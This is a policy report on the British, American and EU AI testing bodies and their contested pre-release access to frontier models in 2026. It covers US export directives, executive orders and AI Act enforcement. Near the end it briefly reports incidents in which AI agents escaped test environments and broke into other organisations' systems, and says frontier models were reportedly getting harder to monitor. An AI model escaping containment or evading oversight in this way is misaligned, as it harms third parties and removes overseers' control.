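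Some of these ties were personal. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and, after joining, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The institute's links to the intelligence services might also reassure a developer worried about theft. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its interim director in 2026 was a former GCHQ official.

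In May 2024, a few weeks after Politico's report, the British institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco that summer. Computer Weekly gave three reasons: closer ties with the US centre, access to technical staff in the Bay Area, and stronger relationships with companies based there, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute planned to start with a technical team and a research director. To the extent that being near developers helped, any government with the money to rent an office there could gain the same advantage.

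The government also paid for computing power. At its launch the institute got priority access to a new £300 million network of supercomputers, which ministers said would increase Britain's capacity thirtyfold. The institute could use the network for research and to run models that anyone can download, so that it had practice and results for comparison before an unreleased model arrived. The network didn't give it access to models on developers' own servers.

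Finally, in May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free software library for writing and running tests of AI models. Inspect can hold a long exchange with a model, connect it to other software and use a second model to grade the answers. Developers can use it to run the same kind of tests on their own systems and to check the institute's methods. But the Japanese and Canadian institutes can use it too, so it probably helped Britain's reputation more than it gave Britain an exclusive advantage.

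The order of events fits but doesn't prove a mixed explanation, in which political attention led developers to promise access and the institute's growing ability helped it obtain the models. The developers also faced more public pressure after Politico's report, and Anthropic supplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet only two months later.

### The American agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 the US centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover evaluations before release, further assessments afterwards and related research. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. It now had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta.

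The expansion surprised observers, who had expected early in Trump's term that the centre would turn from safety towards speeding up AI. The centre also had a new director, Chris Fall, who took over after the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, four days into the job. The agreements remained in place, which suggests that they depended more on the government behind the centre than on the people running it.

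In autumn 2024 the centre's then director claimed that every leading developer had committed to cooperate, but three of them did not sign standing agreements until 2026, well over a year later. Google DeepMind, reportedly the only developer to have given Britain early access by April 2024, was among the last to sign with the Americans.

On 5 May the UK institute also announced a collaboration with Microsoft to evaluate dangerous capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand AI's risks.

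### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Times reported that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

Unlike earlier models, Mythos Preview wasn't released publicly, so institutes without Anthropic's permission, including the EU's, couldn't test it at all.

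The main finding came from the UK institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. According to the Times, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. The institute later described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations from start to finish, so the first was presumably Mythos Preview.

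Eighteen months earlier, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 36% of the institute's apprentice-level challenges. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but finishing a 32-step attack requires carrying the results of each step into the next, which the models of early 2024 had failed to do. The attack was simulated, and a real network may have defenders who notice and respond.

The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, which is less time than its 2024 timetable allowed for even light tests and a report. It probably had the model before the public knew about it, though it may instead have become much faster. Security experts cited the results widely, partly because so few people outside Anthropic could use the model to check the company's claims.

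The Times didn't report why Anthropic chose Britain. By then the company had been giving the UK institute unreleased models for nearly two years, and it had restructured some of its defences after British and American testers broke them. It also had a strong reason to limit the number of testers, since each additional one was another place a dangerous model could leak from. Both considerations would favour a partner Anthropic already knew, regardless of how that partner first gained access.

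Earlier access did not guarantee that Britain could test the next model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called early testing very difficult in 2024, but by 2026 he was describing third-party testing as "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to CEPA. Yet in September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, eWeek reported.

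## How the United States used its power over access in 2026

The US government had already spent much of the summer intervening in who could use new American models when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in September 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two best models, and later that month it asked OpenAI to limit a release. In September it reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them.

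Anthropic's model names are easy to confuse, and some news reports mix them up. The company announced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and reserved all three for selected organisations. Its Fable models are the versions for general use. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, for instance, reports that the UK institute received Mythos 5 in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview.

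### What a home government can do

The United States can put pressure on an American developer in four ways:

- Legal orders: the company must obey or persuade a court to intervene.
- Purchasing: federal agencies can buy from the company, stop buying or favour a rival.
- Classified knowledge: officials can act on evidence or criteria that outsiders can't examine.
- Requests backed by the possibility of an order: the company may refuse, but it knows officials could probably compel it.

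Foreign governments are also customers and also keep secrets, but the home government's requests carry more weight because only it can readily order a company to cut off its users around the world.

In 2026, the US government began by using its power as a customer. Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, in a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, designated the company a national security supply-chain risk, and in February President Trump told the government to "immediately cease" using its technology, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. Trump's instruction bound federal agencies but not Anthropic, which challenged the measures in court. A company with many other customers can survive this kind of pressure, and a government has less leverage once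 it has stopped buying.

Developers may respond more to the prospect of winning a contract than to the threat of losing one. RUSI argued that giving the US government early access can help a developer win federal work. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to the administration to keep receiving federal contracts. Trump and other officials have also favoured taking stakes in AI companies, as the government did in 2025 when it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

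### From an objection to an executive order

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with companies including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. In the spring it proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120. The White House objected on security grounds. Officials also reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without slowing the government's own use of the model. The government had just told its agencies to drop Anthropic, so this worry suggests that some of them wanted Mythos Preview anyway.

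The White House objected but didn't issue an order, and its objection didn't stop Anthropic for long. On 2 June the company announced wider access to Mythos. The White House may have withdrawn its objection by then, so Anthropic may not have been defying it.

The same day, the White House published an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", directing agencies to set up a voluntary testing scheme for developers. The US government gets access to "covered models" before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models count. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory to make the scheme.

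The classified threshold gives officials some power even if the scheme stays voluntary. A developer that wants to send a new model to the UK institute but can't see the threshold has to ask officials whether the model is covered. The government may tell developers what the threshold is, but the UK institute still couldn't check whether the scheme was the real reason for a delay.

### The directive of 12 June

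Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, which would explain why the directive included foreign employees in the United States.

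Unlike the executive order, the directive was binding on the company. *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access*, an Australian campaign document, says the directive required a licence for any export. If so, the Commerce Department could have restored access for selected foreign users, but a campaign letter is weak evidence of what a legal text says. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, including Americans, to avoid the difficulties of complying. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member of the House of Lords complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes.

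Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports that the two sides gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. The administration suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. It was also worried about a jailbreak that Amazon had reportedly found. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been uncooperative when the administration asked him to fix the problem. According to Sacks, the company had put keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety.

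Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that by that standard, practically no developer could launch a new model.

The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the argument. But a jailbreak works as well for an American user as for a foreign one, so an order against foreigners wouldn't have fixed it. The directive makes more sense as a response to the suspected Chinese access, or as a way to make Anthropic negotiate.

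As worded, the directive also shut out British testers. The UK institute had at least seen Fable 5 by then. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that it was among a handful of organisations with access to "both Mythos and Fable" before release. It isn't clear whether "Mythos" meant Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

Anthropic was already holding daily online meetings with officials, and the following week it sent senior technical staff to Washington. At the G7 summit in Evian, European leaders met Trump and Amodei but didn't discuss the directive. RUSI called the meeting an attempt to join a conversation between the White House and one company. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company and the government began work on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are.

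The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is less clear when it lifted those on Mythos 5, but the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing that model in September. Foreign users had lost access to both models for weeks without Congress passing a law, and no foreign government appears to have had any say in when access was restored.

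### Requests after the directive

Later in June, two White House offices stepped in before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6. The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked the company to offer it at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

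OpenAI planned a limited rollout. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks later. The request did not oblige him to agree. But he had discussed the model with Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic earlier that month. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

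Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The directive can't have started this cooperation, but it probably made refusing look riskier to OpenAI.

In July, CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays CNBC's account, which relies on two anonymous sources. One of them said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would let the White House decide which companies got new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

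Both accounts could be literally true. The government could approve the recipients without approving the release, and a company could volunteer for a programme and then have to follow its rules. These distinctions matter little in practice if a developer offers a model only to listed partners, because the government then decides who gets it. However, the lists mostly cover companies defending their own systems, not institutes running tests.

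Home-government pressure is also limited, because a Commerce Department order can keep a British tester away from an American model but can't do much about one made in China. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on the day of CNBC's report, and it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, complained that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules.

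In August the administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published it. By then organisations from the left and the right had written to ask for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The text might have clarified basic points, such as whether participating developers had to wait for American tests before sharing a model abroad. Without it, foreign institutes had to learn the rules from news reports and what developers did.

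| Date in 2026 | American action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| February | Instruction to stop using Anthropic's technology | Binding on agencies |
| Spring | Objection to wider access to Mythos Preview | Not binding |
| 2 June | Executive order on early government testing | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic |
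| Late June | Limits on the release of GPT-5.6 | Request |
| July | Approval of partner lists | Disputed |
| August | Framework for testing frontier models | Voluntary, according to the government |
| September | American testing before British testing | Request |

### Britain loses early access to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners in Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let the UK institute test it before release, although comparable American organisations had access. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies.

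The Financial Times called this the first time the institute had missed a major model before launch, and ITPro called it a first for Anthropic's models. Both claims are right only if they mean the first time since 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 without giving the institute early access.

The company didn't explain its decision, but *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes its launch announcement as saying that Anthropic was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more domestic and international partners. The government therefore already had some part in deciding who else would get Mythos 5.1. It is unknown whether officials had told Anthropic to leave Britain out or the company preferred not to risk a repeat of June's events.

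The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had written to him on 7 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) because the committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for an answer, and then been offered a date when its members would be away.

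ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as telling Byrne that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute talked to Anthropic daily and had long-standing arrangements to test models from major developers. It had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another passage, in which he said that trusted relationships let the institute test "a range of models" representing jumps in capability across the industry.

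The carefully worded letter confirms the gap and says that Britain was treated like every other foreign country, but it doesn't say who decided on an American-only release. Its phrase "a range of models" would be accurate even if the institute missed some.

Lack of skill is unlikely to be why the British institute missed out on Mythos 5.1, because it tested Astra at about the same time. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the institute had more overall capacity than the US centre, and called the decision a "worrying precedent". Britain would also come first if access depended on funding, since the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

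Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected the situation to get worse. He argued that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and could see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. In his view, good work wouldn't protect the UK institute, because the objection is to any foreign government having early access.

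### The September request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to ITPro, the request concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. The companies and the White House either declined to comment or didn't reply.

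Officials in both countries have anonymously described Washington's request, so the evidence that it was made is fairly good. The evidence that the companies complied is weaker. Politico said Anthropic appeared to have done so, but its example was Mythos 5.1, which had come out more than three weeks earlier. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the American request led Anthropic to withhold that model, but the public record doesn't establish that the request came first.

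A senior American official said that the United States wanted to make sure its systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. There is a reasonable case for this. In April, the UK institute found in tests that Mythos Preview was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. A government that gets access to such a model first can look for holes in its own networks and close them before others find them.

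A rule that only sets the order of testing can still leave the second tester with no early access. The June order lets American agencies have a model for 30 days before release. If they use all 30 days and the developer releases the model the next morning, British testers get no time with it before release, even though nobody has banned them from testing.

### "Every new frontier model"

The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". On the strictest reading, that means no foreign institute gets any frontier model before its release. GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample, because both de Zoete and a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the UK institute had tested it before release. Fable 5 is another, if the minister's statement to the Lords was right.

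The official may have meant only that Americans test first and allies later, possibly still before release. Astra could fit that policy if OpenAI gave it to the US centre, waited for the results and then sent it to London a few days before release. Checking this would require knowing when each institute received the model, and neither government has given those dates.

Or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. Bloomberg described the September request as a change of US policy. Officials might have applied it first to Mythos 5.1 and only later to OpenAI, or they might have worried more about the Mythos models because of what they can do in a cyberattack. What is known about British access fits a policy that officials applied unevenly better than a fixed rule:

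| Model | Developer | Access for the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Tested in April |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Before release, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Possibly before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Subject to the American request; outcome unclear |
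| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI | Subject to the American request; outcome unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under test on 12 October |

Astra is also a reason not to treat what happened in September as a complete loss of access. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. The government also played down the September request when Politico reported it.

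### The October reversal

News of the request came out at a bad time for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had gone to the United Nations that week to offer Britain as an "honest broker" between countries on AI, with the institute in a leading role. He met Trump in New York on 22 September. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Telegraph had already reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for a change. According to the Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit, Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped start conversations between ministers and technology executives.

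Narayan's announcement is weaker evidence of a reversal than the headlines suggested. The only model he named was Argon, which belongs to Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The phrase "now conducting" doesn't establish that the tests began before Google gave the model to any customers. Narayan said Britain had worked with Washington to "retain" access, which was consistent with ministers never having admitted losing it. The public evidence for a reversal comes only from him and the Telegraph.

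Still, he said publicly that Britain would be able to test the latest models, and a refusal by Washington would have quickly embarrassed him, so something had probably changed. What the Americans wanted in return, if anything, isn't known. The royal summit, the close alliance and the institute's work, which developers said they valued, might each have helped Britain. The institute's technical ability was much the same in October as in September, so the change probably came from politics.

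When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The government was already trying to reduce that reliance. In June the minister in the Lords had described £1.6 billion for Britain's own AI capabilities, £500 million directly into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan. A group including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had announced that it would help design a British frontier model, but neither the model nor the government's spending would give the institute leverage over the next American release.

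Developers soon had newer models for the UK institute to test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes results from Gray Swan, a testing startup, for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. It is still unclear whether the institute got any of the three before release. This would be especially useful to know for Fable 5.2, because its developer withheld Mythos 5.1.

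### The US centre moves towards the White House

On the day of Narayan's announcement, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

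Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the same two men to help manage the centre. Their offices made the GPT-5.6 request in June, and Cairncross's office made the request about British testing in September. If the report is right, Cairncross's office was already helping to run the American centre whose testers it wanted to go first.

In the November story that La Nación carried, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials as saying that staff at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remained in the Commerce Department but had no permanent director. Chris Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

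Critics worried that the White House might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which is the immediate problem for foreign institutes, and Congress began asking why in August. In 2024 anyone could read the joint British and American results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Now an institute that has to wait for American tests may never see the results.

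The centre has few resources for the five developers it has agreements with, which could make the wait longer. If every important American model must pass through it before going to an ally, a shortage of American testers could delay British tests even when nobody in Washington objects to them.

It also became harder to tell who made the decisions. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The other members he named came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). None came from the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive and signs the centre's agreements with developers.

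Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. Until then, a British minister who wants to keep early access may have to persuade Lutnick, Cairncross and Clayton, as well as the developer.

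## The European Union: legal powers and a large market, but late access

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that lets it order a developer to hand over a model for testing. It also has a large market that American developers want to sell in. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have their headquarters elsewhere, so the EU is a good test of whether law and market size can make up for not hosting the developers. In 2026 its cybersecurity agency waited more than three months for an Anthropic model after the company first offered access, and by the time it got access, a newer version was out. For most of that wait, the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't yet enforce the law.

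### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them started only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its AI Office does most of the work. Four articles of the Act matter most for access:

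| Article | Power | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The request must state a purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Article 91 information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Request corrective measures | In extreme cases, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

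The fine ceilings come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% ceiling applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider "shall supply the information requested". The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information the Office already has isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The second ground covers only models that pose systemic risk. The Commission identifies these partly by a threshold that it can update, and can add others because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

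Either way, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model through an API (the interface software uses to send it requests) or by other means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to run the tests.

Under the European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, access may include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can see, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic reported giving the British or American institutes. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests.

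### Whether the Act reaches an unreleased model

The Act is much weaker on timing. Article 3(63), as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. The same site's *Article 91* notes that a "provider" under Article 3(3) is likewise someone who places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. A developer still testing a model internally therefore probably doesn't have to give the Commission a copy.

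In April, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, applied this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, telling Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the market, and that a release would have brought binding obligations. But The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* points to an exception in the EU's guidelines. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there.

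Under the exception, the Commission could argue that the Act already covers an unreleased model if the developer relies on it to run a service for European customers. A model that only a few vetted partners may use is a harder case. The Commission could argue that supplying it to a European partner puts it on the market, while the developer could call the programme an extended test. When Politico asked about Mythos Preview, a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were examining the implications under EU law.

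The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act urgently to keep a model off the European market if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This could give the Commission some influence over a release, but it doesn't give the Commission an early copy to test. The regulation sets out procedures for using the Act, so it can't easily extend the Act to models that the definition leaves out.

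### European agencies and Mythos Preview

In April, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos Preview. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given it meaningful insight into how the model worked. That may have helped the BSI prepare for attacks, but without access to the model it couldn't check Anthropic's claims.

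Plattner also said it was an urgent question for national and European security whether such powerful tools would reach the open market.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office was already talking to the company about the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, but didn't say whether those talks covered Mythos or whether it had received access to the model. The survey's evidence of exclusion is therefore strongest for the BSI, though no European agency claimed to have tested the model.

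The events of that month didn't really test the law, because enforcement was still almost four months away. The Commission could ask Anthropic for the model but couldn't have fined it for refusing, even if the Act had clearly applied.

### OpenAI's offer

In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, welcomed the offer and said talks would continue that week. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission hadn't decided who would use the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's technology department as candidates. When Politico asked what would stop the model falling into the wrong hands, he said only that the Commission would take precautions.

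By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos. Regnier said these had gone well but that it was too early to speculate about access. He wouldn't say whether the Commission had asked for the model, so it isn't clear that Anthropic had refused anything.

OpenAI's offer seems to have led to regular access. AFP reported that ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, by 10 September (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). AFP didn't say when ENISA got Astra or whether it could test the model before release. But OpenAI gave an EU body a very capable model while another American developer was still negotiating, so being based outside the United States can't have ruled out access.

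### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after EU lobbying. The breakthrough came at a meeting in San Francisco, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, according to *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), from the Slovak news site Info.sk. Some reports treated the matter as settled. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* described only an agreement in principle, despite its headline, and ENISA did not gain access until September.

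The first obstacle was agreeing on terms. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Info.sk adds that Anthropic's access to EU systems in return was a sensitive question. This detail needs better confirmation, but such a request could have been practical, since a model can't find flaws in systems it can't access.

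The second obstacle was Washington's June export-control directive, issued while the two sides were still negotiating. The White House later eased the restrictions, but Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access came three months after the model's release to selected partners. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which the Commission said ENISA wouldn't get.

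The kind of access ENISA got is also uncertain. Techzine reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defence. If it joined on ordinary terms, it may have received the model to use rather than to evaluate, and Regnier's word "testing" could describe either. He announced access for ENISA, not for the AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network and has the power to evaluate models under the Act.

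### The first use of the new powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirming the requests.

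One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which Virkkunen didn't name. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft by people or AI, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright.

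The August requests are best understood as legally binding. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some AI systems a company can ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it sends a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models. But Euractiv says the Commission would send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering.

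The companies answered, and in Lisbon in November, 11 weeks after the requests went out, Virkkunen said the AI Office was analysing the replies. Anthropic had moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 within three months, so a procedure that starts with questions and moves to testing only if the answers are insufficient could easily finish after the developer has released a newer model.

Virkkunen also said in Lisbon that on 6 November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*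 that officials also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

October reports make the sequence less clear. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reported that the Commission was demanding information from the two companies by 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office acted because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. But Virkkunen described these requests as covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so there may have been no separate round of requests in October.

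The Act may not cover the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far it applies. One possible reason is that the Act excludes models in development, and the agents escaped during tests. A company could answer the Commission's questions while denying that the Act required it to.

The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said officials lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She suspected that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Access to a model would only partly help the Commission, because finding out what an agent did last July also requires the developer's records.

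There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to evaluate a model. In November a group of organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for such evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this work.

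Staffing is another constraint. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission wanted 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The Decoder blamed earlier recruitment problems on rigid pay and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs.

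### What moved the companies

The law can't have compelled OpenAI and Anthropic to make their first offers, because both made them before the Commission could enforce the Act. Anthropic also made its offer to ENISA, which has no power under Articles 91 and 92 to demand a model. But both companies knew when enforcement would begin and had reason to want good relations with the Commission by then. The August requests, which covered outside evaluators' access, may have added pressure, since they came 17 days before the Commission announced ENISA's access. Nobody involved has publicly connected the requests to that access, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement".

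The evidence for lobbying is more direct, because Bloomberg reported that Anthropic made its proposal after the lobbying. The law and the market may also have been causes, since Anthropic was more likely to listen to the Commission than to a government with no power over its European business.

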